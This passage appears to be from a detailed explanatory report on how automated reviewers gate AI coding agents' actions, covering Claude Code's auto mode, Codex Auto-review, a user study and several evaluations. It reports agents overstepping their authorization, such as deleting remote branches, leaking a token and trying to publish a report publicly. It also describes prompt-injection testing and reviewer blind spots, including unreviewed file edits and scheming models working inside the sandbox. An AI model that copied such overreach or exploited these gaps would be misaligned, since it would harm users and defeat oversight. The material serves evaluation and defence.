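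One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model decided in advance which actions could run and which needed the person's approval. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

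| | Person decides every action | Model allows or asks | Person's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group that wrote its own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that decided every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-assisted group, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time in such a short session.

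Most of the rules left the decision to a prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

The high approval rate at the prompt is somewhat hard to compare, because people who chose "never" did not see prompts for the actions their rules blocked. Even counting those automatic blocks, 60% of overreach actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the group where people decided every action. The reason is unclear from Yan's data. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so feeling in control did not indicate how much overreach they blocked.

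The model-assisted group also provides evidence about how people act when they can overrule a reviewer. The model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who knew that it referred only actions it was uncertain about. They approved 46% of the overreach actions, slightly more than the group without a model did. If the model had refused every action it referred, it would have stopped all seven overreach actions, but also three of the eleven necessary ones, including the airport ride.

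*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) concludes from a simulation that cutting prompts helps only if the remaining ones are those that matter. That result depends on assumptions about how quickly people tire. In Yan's experiment, the model selected the prompts that mattered, but people still approved nearly half of the overreach.

Overreach in this experiment was much milder than the commands in Anthropic's study. For example, most participants approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and may have welcomed it. No real money or private data was at stake, and developers might behave differently with a tool they know. After the initial random assignment, Yan recruited more people for the rules group only, but the initial sample showed a similar result, with a 25.0-point gap between the rules group and the group that decided every action.

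For private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and 10 chose "never". Choosing "never" would have blocked overreach without stopping any necessary work, because all the private-data actions in the simulated day were overreach. Participants could not know this in advance. A developer often knows more about the work ahead, and can rule out access to something like the web shop's database password before the session starts.

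## Auto mode in Claude Code

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's approval prompts with an automated reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks the agent's actions while the developer does something else. Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026) announced it as a research preview. In August, Anthropic made it the default for most subscribers, partly because paid testers in a study refused far fewer dangerous commands than the reviewer blocked.

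Anthropic tuned the reviewer for overeager actions and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both from internal testing. In one, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. In another, an agent tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database.

### The path of an action

The reviewer evaluates only some of the agent's actions. Claude Code puts each proposed action through up to three steps, stopping at the first that produces a decision.

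1. *Rules and safe tools.* The user's deny, ask and allow rules apply first. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, also run at this point.

2. *File edits inside the project.* These run without review, which saves time on the most common kind of work.

3. *The reviewer.* It judges everything else, including shell commands, web fetches, calls to outside tools and file changes outside the project.

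Claude Code suspends broad allow rules, such as one for every Python command, when a session enters auto mode, because they would defeat this arrangement. It restores them when the session leaves auto mode. Anthropic admits that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete.

Narrow allow rules, such as one for running the project's tests, still apply. Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can let a destructive command through if the person who wrote the rule did not foresee every option the command accepts. The `classifyAllShell` setting suspends all allow rules for shell commands, so nearly all shell commands go to the reviewer. The agent then has to wait for a decision on commands that would otherwise run immediately.

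According to Anthropic's documentation, the exemption for file edits does not cover protected files, such as Claude Code's own configuration. Changes to these files go to the reviewer even if an allow rule covers them.

### What the reviewer reads

In the March design, the reviewer received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removed the agent's prose and the results of the tool calls.

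Anthropic removed the agent's prose so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision. An agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a database was certainly a test copy, and a reviewing model that read this could accept the claim as true.

Auto mode withholds tool results from the reviewer because planted instructions usually enter a session through them. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's secrets to a web address for "validation", and the agent obeys. The reviewer never sees the file, but it can still block the command because the command sends secrets to an outside address and the user did not request that.

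Anthropic compared this design with two others. A reviewer that also read the prose and the tool results did worse on real overeager actions, perhaps because the transcript was longer and the agent's account influenced the decision. A reviewer that read only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The reviewer does not receive tool results, so it often cannot check facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer cannot check whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation in return for resistance to prompt injection.

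Later versions of Claude Code give the reviewer some of the missing information. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` and reports to the reviewer whether there is any. A newer rule covers certain forced deletions that use a variable to specify the target. If the variable's value came only from earlier output, the reviewer blocks the command until the agent writes out the exact path or the user names it.

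The reviewer now also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent, which helps it follow a team's conventions, such as a ban on overwriting history. But CLAUDE.md often arrives with the project, so text that the user did not write can influence the reviewer. Claude Code guards against this danger in a project's settings files by ignoring auto mode rules there, because a downloaded project could include rules that grant it exceptions.

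### Two stages and four kinds of rule

The reviewer works in two stages to save time and money. In the first, the model is instructed to err towards blocking and outputs a single token, block or allow. Most actions pass and run immediately. If an action is flagged, the model receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second decision is final. Only the last instruction differs between the stages, so the service can reuse most of the computation from the first.

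The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged, and it can release them. It can therefore reduce false blocks but not misses, and in practice it adds some misses by wrongly releasing flagged actions.

Anthropic instructs the reviewer to judge an action's real effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer considers what the script does. It treats a chain of commands as one action.

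The default policy in March had more than 20 rules for what to block. They covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside code or credentials without good reason, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. Anthropic's current configuration guide sorts the reviewer's rules and exceptions into four levels:

| Level | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hard denial | Blocks the action even if the user asked for it |
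| Soft denial | Blocks the action unless an exception or the user's explicit request overrides it |
| Exception | Lifts a soft denial for a known harmless case, such as installing packages the project already lists |
| Explicit request | Lifts a soft denial if the user's message describes the exact action |

A general request does not count as explicit authorization. "Clean up the repo" does not authorize a force-push, which overwrites the history in the remote repository, but "force-push this branch" does.

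### "Clean up old branches"

One incident in Anthropic's log began when a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent deleted branches from the remote repository. With auto mode, by Anthropic's account, the same request should go like this:

1. The agent lists the remote branches. This is a read-only command, which normally runs without review. The agent reads the list, but the reviewer does not.

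2. The agent selects the branches whose names fit a pattern and proposes a command to delete them from the remote repository. If the user has no rule for this command, it goes to the reviewer.

3. The first stage flags the command.

4. The second stage considers the effect and the request. Deleting shared branches is destructive and hard to reverse. The user did not say which branches were old and may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The reviewer blocks the command.

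5. The agent receives the refusal. It can clean up local branches instead, or show the user the remote ones and ask.

If the user replies with the names of three remote branches and tells the agent to delete them, that message describes the exact action and should lift the soft denial. The reviewer still can't determine whether a colleague needs one of those branches, so the user has to know that.

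### Prompt injection and subagents

The agent needs tool results to work, so it still reads them even though they are hidden from the reviewer. A separate check, which Anthropic calls a probe, scans each result before the agent reads it. If the text looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the probe leaves it in place but adds a warning and an instruction to return to what the user asked for.

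An attacker then has to get past the probe, redirect the agent despite any warning, and produce an action that the reviewer accepts. Anthropic's March evaluation did not measure how often all three happen. In a later test commissioned by Anthropic, no injection succeeded against auto mode, but Willison wanted more independent confirmation of that result. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) relays security researcher Johann Rehberger's claim that an attack he found gets past auto mode 80% of the time.

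Claude can also delegate part of a task to a subagent, a second agent with its own conversation. In that conversation, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. A deletion the user never requested would therefore look authorized to a reviewer that read only the subagent's transcript.

According to Anthropic's documentation, the reviewer checks a subagent at three points. It assesses the delegated task before the subagent starts, judges the subagent's actions during the run, and examines the full history at the end. The final check can't prevent harmful actions the subagent has already taken. If it finds a problem, Claude Code adds a warning to the subagent's results but still delivers them.

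Anthropic's March article described the check before a subagent starts, but the documentation says that versions before 2.1.178 did not perform it. *Claude Code v2.1.182 to v2.1.183 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) dates version 2.1.183 to 19 June, so the check was probably missing for much of auto mode's first three months.

### After a denial

When Claude Code denies an action, it tells the agent to look for a safer way forward and not to work around the block. In most sessions, newer versions give the agent the fixed text "Blocked by classifier" instead of a written explanation.

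If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user instead. Any allowed action resets the consecutive count but not the total. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

Anthropic measured a false-block rate of 0.4% in March. At that rate, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless calls on average before 20 were wrongly blocked. Sessions may reach the limit sooner if the reviewer does not recognize a company's servers and keeps blocking the same routine step. In that case, Anthropic advises administrators to describe trusted servers and repositories in the settings.

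The limit gives less protection against an agent that keeps trying. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time, and at least one of 20 would get through 98% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but a low limit still matters because it gives the agent fewer chances.

In March, unattended runs ended when they reached the limit on denials, because nobody was there to answer a prompt. According to the current documentation, Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. A single false block that pushes a run over the limit can no longer waste a night's work, but the agent can keep trying after 20 denials.

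### The March 2026 evaluation

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions:

| | False blocks, 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first stage alone would have blocked about 850 of the real calls, which came from Anthropic's employees. Adding the second stage reduced this to about 40, but the reviewer then missed about five more of the 52 overeager actions and 39 more of the 1,000 leaks.

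Anthropic does not say whether the 10,000 calls included file reads and project edits, which never reach the reviewer. If the 10,000 calls did include them, the false-block rate among the calls the reviewer checked would be higher than 0.4%.

The miss rate for overeager actions matters most to an ordinary user, and it is the least certain figure in the table. If the 17% is 9 of 52 actions, the 95% interval is about 9% to 30%. The first-stage rate of 6.6% is not a whole number of actions out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

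Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which could also be harder for a model to detect. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and compare designs, so the reviewer may do worse on new examples.

The leaks were synthetic, and many used disguised commands. The reviewer missed a smaller share of the leaks than of the overeager actions, perhaps because sending secrets to a stranger's server looks wrong in almost any session, while an overeager deletion may look just like one the user wanted.

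### Danger recognized, consent misjudged

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified a dangerous action, such as overwriting history or deleting something, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

In one example, the user said "Clean up the PR" (pull request). The agent chose to force-push, and the reviewer treated the request as permission, although the user had said nothing about overwriting history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session, and the reviewer treated that as approval for the next one.

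These errors come from misjudging how far a few words of permission extend, so better knowledge of dangerous commands would not prevent them. People often leave the extent vague because they expect a colleague to understand. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good. A reviewer that required explicit permission for every consequence would send the user back to answering prompts.

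Users can reduce ambiguity by stating limits explicitly. Anthropic says that if a user writes "don't push" or "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewer blocks matching actions even if the default rules would allow them. The agent cannot lift the restriction by deciding that a condition has been met.

However, Claude Code does not store these statements as rules. The reviewer rereads the conversation to find them, so it can miss a restriction if Claude Code has replaced old messages in a long session with a summary that leaves the restriction out. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must not happen.

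### Apollo Research's synthetic attacks

After March, Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup, on a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and noted which attacks the reviewer missed. It showed Anthropic a set of these attacks, and Anthropic changed the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting.

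Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across seen and unseen attacks combined, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The combined rate includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the reviewer, so the result for unseen attacks is more useful. Anthropic does not give a separate miss rate for unseen attacks. If that rate also started at 12%, catching half of the earlier misses and losing 2% of the earlier catches would bring it to about 8%, which would mean most of the improvement carried over to new attacks. Without the number of attacks, outsiders cannot calculate how much of the change might be due to chance.

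The 7% is not an update of the 17% from March, because Apollo's attacks were deliberately malicious, more so than anything Anthropic expects Claude to do unprompted. Most of the March misses came from misjudging the user's consent, and an attacker's action rarely appears to have that consent.

### A stress test with ambiguous tasks

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests they had written with a clear purpose but unclear limits. These covered four kinds of maintenance work: cancelling computing jobs, deleting stored files, cleaning up branches and restarting services. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many things the action would affect and how serious a mistake would be.

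Each test environment contained targets that the agent was allowed to change and similar ones that it was not. In one case, the agent was allowed to cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`. Ji and colleagues listed the permitted targets in advance, and a model compared the agent's actions with the list. The model's judgements agreed well with a person's on a sample of 50 (a kappa of 0.82).

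The agent made 253 changes, of which 142 went beyond what the user had authorized. Auto mode let 115 of those through, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The 81% is therefore a share of unsafe actions and not of the 128 requests. The paper's totals and rates give this breakdown:

| | Unsafe actions | Missed | Harmless actions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the reviewer judged | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
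| File edits that skipped the reviewer | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All actions | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

More than 40% of the misses were file edits inside the project, which auto mode does not review. The test environments recorded the state of jobs, stored files and services in ordinary project files. When the agent could not find the command it expected, it often edited those files directly. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was using the most natural tool available, not trying to avoid the reviewer.

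Editing a file in the web shop's source code does no harm until somebody runs or publishes it, so the developer has time to review the edit. The exemption is less safe in a project whose files control live systems, because a change may take effect before anyone checks it. A team with such files could add a deny or ask rule for them, since Claude Code applies those rules before it exempts project edits.

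Even without the file edits, the reviewer missed 70.3%, about four times the 17% in Anthropic's March test. The ambiguous requests probably explain the difference. The information that shows which jobs belong to the user often appears only in tool results, which the March design withholds from the reviewer. Ji and colleagues say that their rates are not comparable with the 17%, which came from mistakes in ordinary work.

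A developer can still use the two figures to estimate risk. If one dangerous action in ten resembled those in the stress test and the rest resembled Anthropic's, the overall miss rate would be about 23%. If half did, it would be 49%. No published figure gives the real proportion, but Anthropic's log contains requests like those in the stress test, including requests to cancel a job and clean up branches.

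The reviewer missed 77.3% of the unsafe actions in branch cleanup, one of the stress test's four tasks. Ji and colleagues suggest that its decisions depend more on an action's size than on who owns the target. The reviewer missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the request concerned a single named target and 77.6% when the request covered a wide selection.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. The 95% intervals reported for these two rates overlap (83.3% to 100% and 65.6% to 88.9%), although Ji and colleagues write that they do not. The pattern also weakens within individual tasks.

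False blocks were also common. In settings where a mistake would be serious, auto mode missed 74.7% of unsafe actions and blocked 34.8% of harmless ones, compared with 88.1% and 9.2% in low-risk settings. Many false blocks stopped the agent from restarting production services that the user had asked it to restart. The agent often retried after a refusal, and each retry counted as another action, which inflated the number of blocks.

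The study ran each request once, used a single model as the agent and covered four artificial tasks. One of them, deleting stored files, produced 84 of the 142 unsafe actions. Without that task, the miss rate would be 37 of 58, or 64%. The results describe auto mode as of April. Anthropic has since changed the default reviewer from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 and added rules against deleting resources that the agent did not create and the user did not name. File edits in the project remain exempt.

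### What has changed since launch

Anthropic has added many rules since March. Ishikawa reports that the June update blocked Git commands that destroy work and commands that dismantle infrastructure. Later versions also block actions such as printing a working password into the conversation, disabling a security test, and approving the agent's own pull request.

Anthropic's August post describes hard denials, which block the most serious actions in auto mode whether or not the user consents. The built-in hard denial covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

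A hard denial still depends on the reviewer recognizing that an action would leak data. Users can also delete the built-in rule by accident if they write a new list of hard denials and omit the entry `"$defaults"`, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. Anthropic also warns administrators there that a developer's own exception can override an organization's soft denial. An ordinary deny rule in the organization's managed settings avoids both problems, because Claude Code applies it before consulting the reviewer.

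According to the August post, the reviewer also checks whether a push is going to a public, private or trusted repository. But the configuration guide says that, by default, the reviewer treats a repository as private unless its host and name or something in the conversation suggests otherwise. It could therefore treat a public repository with an ordinary name as private.

Anthropic has loosened some rules. In March, the default policy blocked any push straight to a project's main branch. Version 2.1.203 allowed routine pushes to it, and version 2.1.211 extended this to almost any branch of the repository the agent is working in. Force-pushes and pushes that would leak secrets remain blocked. Auto mode would now let the web shop's agent push its time-zone fix to the main branch, where colleagues and automatic systems could pick it up at once. A developer who wants to check first can add an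 ask rule or protect the branch at the hosting service.

Auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, and Anthropic later extended the default to terminal and VS Code sessions generally. In a 22 October update to the August post, Anthropic announced that most other Claude apps would also use auto mode by default on those three plans.

Claude Code can now have Anthropic's servers check its actions in auto mode. Anthropic's changelog for 6 November describes a change for users who have turned off telemetry (usage reporting) or feature flags (settings that Anthropic controls remotely). If the server cannot check an action for them, Claude Code asks the user or refuses the action. It no longer falls back on its built-in reviewer unless the user chooses to keep it. This is stricter than the default for Claude Code's sandbox, which is to let commands run unprotected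 if the sandbox fails to start.

### Use in companies

For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed three of Anthropic's customers. A team at the payroll company Gusto found that about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May contained a denial, which the article presents as evidence that the reviewer is useful. False blocks could produce the same figure, because if 0.4% of harmless calls were wrongly denied, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless calls would contain at least one false block. The team would have to look at what the reviewer blocked to learn whether it was useful.

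Some of these customers do not use auto mode for everything. One Gusto engineer switches out of it when he works on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request. Nuro's engineers also use deny rules to block recursive deletion, which removes a folder and its contents, so allowing one never depends on how the automated reviewer interprets a vague request.

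## Auto-review in Codex, and a comparison with Claude Code

OpenAI released Auto-review, an automated reviewer for Codex, in April 2026, about a month after Anthropic previewed Claude Code's auto mode. Both companies use a second model to answer requests that would otherwise interrupt the user. Claude Code's reviewer checks most shell commands, whether or not a sandbox is on, while Codex runs commands in its sandbox without review and uses Auto-review only when the agent asks to go beyond the sandbox.

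### Review at the sandbox boundary

Turning on Auto-review does not give the agent any more access. As OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains, the limits on files and network stay the same, and the only change is who answers the agent's requests. Auto-review handles these kinds:

- shell commands that need more access than the sandbox gives
- network connections that the sandbox or a policy has blocked
- file edits outside the folders the agent may write to
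- calls to MCP servers and connected apps, if their settings require approval
- visits by Codex's browser to a new site

Requests to operate an application on the user's screen still go to the user.

In the web shop example, Codex could edit the date calculation and run the tests without review. It would need approval to download the time-zone package, because its sandbox blocks network access by default. Claude Code leaves its sandbox off by default, so its reviewer would check the download and normally the test command too.

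Claude Code's reviewer therefore has more chances than Auto-review to catch something harmful, but a command that it wrongly allows runs with the developer's full access. In Codex, commands that Auto-review does not review cannot use the network or write outside the workspace.

Codex loses this advantage when Auto-review approves a command to run outside the sandbox. The package installer and any code the package runs during installation would then have full access in Codex too. A developer can avoid this by allowing access to the package sites, as the web shop's permission profile does. If Auto-review keeps receiving the same routine requests, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox before configuring the reviewer to approve them.

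### Ten thousand actions at OpenAI

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the design with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use.

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Approved by Auto-review | 713 |
| Refused by Auto-review | 7 |
| Refused, and the agent continued by a safer path | 4 |
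| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With Auto-review, the agent stopped for the user three times, whereas manual approval would have required the user to answer all 720 requests. This 240-fold reduction is close to the overall reduction of roughly 200-fold that Trębacz and colleagues report.

They caution that the proportions depend on the work and the sandbox's settings. OpenAI gives its own engineers a large writable folder and a network policy that already allows expected sites. A developer with a smaller workspace and no network access would probably send a larger share of actions to the reviewer.

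The illustration shows how often Auto-review interrupts people, but not how well it protects them. Some of the 713 actions it approved may have been dangerous, and some of the 7 it refused may have been harmless. The four cases with a "safer path" are also ambiguous, because an agent that tried a different approach after a mistaken refusal would be counted the same way.

### What the reviewer sees

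Auto-review is itself a Codex agent with a narrower task. At launch it used GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and working out what the user wanted, so OpenAI presumably accepted some loss of accuracy to save time or money.

The reviewer receives a shortened transcript and the exact action the agent proposed. The transcript usually includes the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls with their results. It leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks to look up missing facts, though OpenAI says the reviewer rarely does this.

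In its March design, auto mode's reviewer read neither the agent's prose nor the tool results. Auto-review reads both, so it can often check whether a job the agent wants to cancel belongs to the user. Reading both also exposes it to planted instructions and the agent's claims. Auto mode's reviewer did worse on overeager actions when it read this material, but that result may not carry over to Auto-review, which uses a different model and can investigate for itself.

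### After a refusal

When Auto-review refuses an action, Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reasons and tells it not to pursue the same outcome by another route. The agent must find a substantially safer alternative or ask the user. At OpenAI, the agent finds an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals.

Newer versions of Claude Code usually give the agent no reason for a refusal. Reasons make it easier for the agent to find an alternative, but an agent set on the original action can also learn from them which objection it has to overcome. Trębacz and colleagues monitor for attempts to game the reviewer, and Codex limits the number of tries by interrupting the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn.

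Ten refusals in 50 is a 20% rate, far above the 1% in OpenAI's illustration, so a long job with an occasional refusal can continue. Auto mode instead counts refusals across the whole session and pauses at 20, so even scattered refusals can eventually cause a pause.

Users who disagree with a refusal can select the action from a list and approve one retry. Auto-review still checks the retry. It takes the user's approval into account but can refuse again if the policy does not let users authorize that kind of action. Companies can replace part of the policy, and their version takes precedence over a user's. OpenAI publishes the default policy with Codex's source code, so companies can read it before changing it.

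### Allow rules that bypass the reviewer

OpenAI built Auto-review partly because frequent approval prompts were leading users to weaken their protection. Some switched to Full Access, which removes the sandbox and the prompts, and others wrote broad allow rules. In OpenAI's internal traffic, Trębacz and colleagues found a "sizable minority" of users who allowed every command that began with `python`. One configuration file always allowed Codex to start another Codex session with its protections turned off.

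A Codex allow rule also lifts the sandbox, so a user who allows every `python` command removes both protections for any Python code the agent writes.

Claude Code suspends such rules in auto mode. OpenAI's guide describes no equivalent for Auto-review and instead advises users to keep their rules narrow. One example it gives is `cargo test`, which runs a Rust project's tests.

That example may still be too broad. *Lessons From Red-teaming Auto-review, OpenAI's Blocking Monitor* (monika_j and Occhipinti, 2026) recommends never giving standing trust to programs that load arbitrary code, including test runners. An agent can usually edit test code, so a rule that lets tests run outside the sandbox gives the agent more access than the command's name suggests. Running the tests inside the sandbox avoids this problem if they need nothing outside it.

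### OpenAI's April 2026 results

Trębacz and colleagues published several percentages with the launch, and each one answers a different question.

| What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved | 99.1% approved |
| All actions in internal use, including those that stayed in the sandbox | 99.93% went ahead |
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% refused |
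| Synthetic prompt injection cases in selected attack categories | 99.3% refused |
| Synthetic prompt injection cases in all categories | 90.2% refused |
| The hard part of MonitoringBench, a test set of whole agent sessions | Auto-review would refuse at least one action in 96.1% |

The 99.1% figure comes from a sample of internal sessions in March 2026. It implies a false-block rate of 0.9% if the users were right to approve those requests. The 99.93% figure is high mostly because few actions reached the reviewer. In the illustration with 10,000 actions, Auto-review refused 7, so 99.93% went ahead.

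Neither figure measures the miss rate. Suppose users approved 1,000 requests, 10 of which were dangerous. A good reviewer might refuse 9 of the dangerous requests and approve everything else, while a bad one might approve all 10 and refuse 9 harmless ones. Both would score 99.1%, because the test counts the user's approval as the right answer. A reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. This matters in practice because users with approval fatigue can approve dangerous requests.

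OpenAI used synthetic cases to estimate how often Auto-review misses dangerous actions, because such actions are too rare in its real traffic. Auto-review missed 9.7% of the overeager cases, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of overeager actions in March, but this does not show that Auto-review is better. Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions, where it is often unclear how much the user has authorized, and violations may be more obvious in synthetic cases.

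The 99.3% rate for prompt injection covers attempts to run an attacker's code, expose secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included every category, including destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate fell to 90.2%, so Auto-review must have done much worse than average on the added categories. If deletions and tampering were the only additions, and all five categories were the same size, Auto-review would have refused about 77% of the cases in those two.

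Trębacz and colleagues explain that Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because they were not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. If they are right, some of the misses are errors in the test's labels. But seriousness depends on the project. Deleting a generated file may be harmless, while the same command in another folder could destroy the only copy of someone's data.

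It is also hard to tell from the MonitoringBench result how much harm Auto-review would prevent, because the result counts a session as caught if Auto-review would refuse any action in it. The refused action might come after the harm or be a harmless step in a harmful session. The post does not give the number of cases behind any of these rates, so readers cannot calculate margins of error.

### What Auto-review cannot catch

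OpenAI says Auto-review does not guarantee security. In the company's own testing, people and automated systems found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues were fixing these weaknesses but did not expect this kind of reviewer to become fully predictable.

Auto-review also doesn't check actions that stay inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (November 2026) acknowledges that some of these can do harm. An agent could change code that later runs outside the sandbox, as with the web shop's build script. In OpenAI's example, the developer's editor runs the code automatically and Git might not list the change, so a developer who relies on Git to find changes could miss it. OpenAI relies partly on the model's training to prevent this.

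A model that deliberately hides its intentions could make a harmful request look routine, or avoid review by working inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues therefore warn against treating Auto-review as protection from scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal of its own. They recommend additional checks, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning, which Auto-review does not receive.

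### The Trajectory Labs test

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested both products against prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results in August, in the post that announced auto mode as a default. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data or financial fraud.

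Trajectory Labs also ran both products without their reviewers, which helps separate the model's own resistance to attacks from the protection that the product's safeguards add.

| | Claude models | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Without the reviewer | 0.09% of attacks succeeded | 19.03% succeeded |
| With the reviewer | 0% | 5.83% |

The 0% applies to three recent Claude models, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, each of which faced 720 attacks in auto mode. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three models, it represents 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol correspond to 137 and 42 successes in 720.

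Most of the gap between the two products therefore existed before any reviewer was added. More attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review than against the Claude models with no reviewer. The test also provides little evidence about how good auto mode's reviewer is, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack on their own, leaving about two for the reviewer and the probe that scans tool results to stop.

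In Codex, the attack success rate fell by 69%, but the reviewer may not have caused the whole drop. OpenAI defines Full Access as having neither a sandbox nor approval requests, so switching from it to Auto-review adds both the sandbox and the reviewer. Anthropic's post does not separate their effects. A third run, with the sandbox on and every request to leave it refused, would have shown how many attacks the sandbox stops without a reviewer.

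The tools in the test may also have affected the two reviewers differently. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to the web through the same MCP browser tools. Claude Code's reviewer normally reviews calls to outside tools, while Auto-review reviews an MCP call only if the tool's description or settings require approval. Anthropic does not say how Trajectory Labs configured approval for the browser tools. Auto-review may have approved the actions in some of the 42 successful attacks and never reviewed those in others. A developer could fix the second problem by changing the settings, but not the first.

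Using the same browser tools made the comparison more even but excluded the safeguards in the two companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic therefore says the results measure the underlying models rather than every protection a real installation might have. OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks, so the overall rate may be a poor guide for a developer whose agent rarely uses a browser.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

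Anthropic paid for the test and had a commercial interest in the outcome. It reduced the risk of bias by using an outside tester and withholding the scenarios from its own staff. It also ran GPT-5.6 Sol at the highest reasoning setting and the Claude models at a lower one, called "high".

Trajectory Labs optimized the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that does not appear in the results, so every tested model faced attacks designed for a different one. Attacks tuned to one Claude model might work better on its successors than on another company's models, so this did not clearly favour Claude. Real attackers can tune their attacks to the model and reviewer they want to defeat, and a fixed set of attacks does not measure how well either product would withstand such attacks.

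There were also only 72 scenarios, and the ten runs of each were not independent attacks. The 42 successes in Codex could therefore have come from five scenarios that nearly always worked or from many that worked occasionally. No attack succeeded against auto mode, but that result is statistically compatible with up to about 4% of similar scenarios being able to succeed.

Rehberger's later attack on auto mode indicates that it is not immune, despite the zero. According to Willison, auto mode even blocked the agent's attempts to stop the harmful code in a few cases. The attack shows what a determined attacker can achieve, but a single success doesn't show how often ordinary attacks work.

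A fairer comparison would give each reviewer the same agent and the same proposed actions. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) does this for several research systems by replacing only the approval step in a common test harness. It also tests auto mode, but runs it through Claude Code with `gpt-5.6-luna` as the reviewer model. Its auto mode results therefore apply to Anthropic's rules and software with a substitute model, not to the default product.

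### Newer versions and outside reviews

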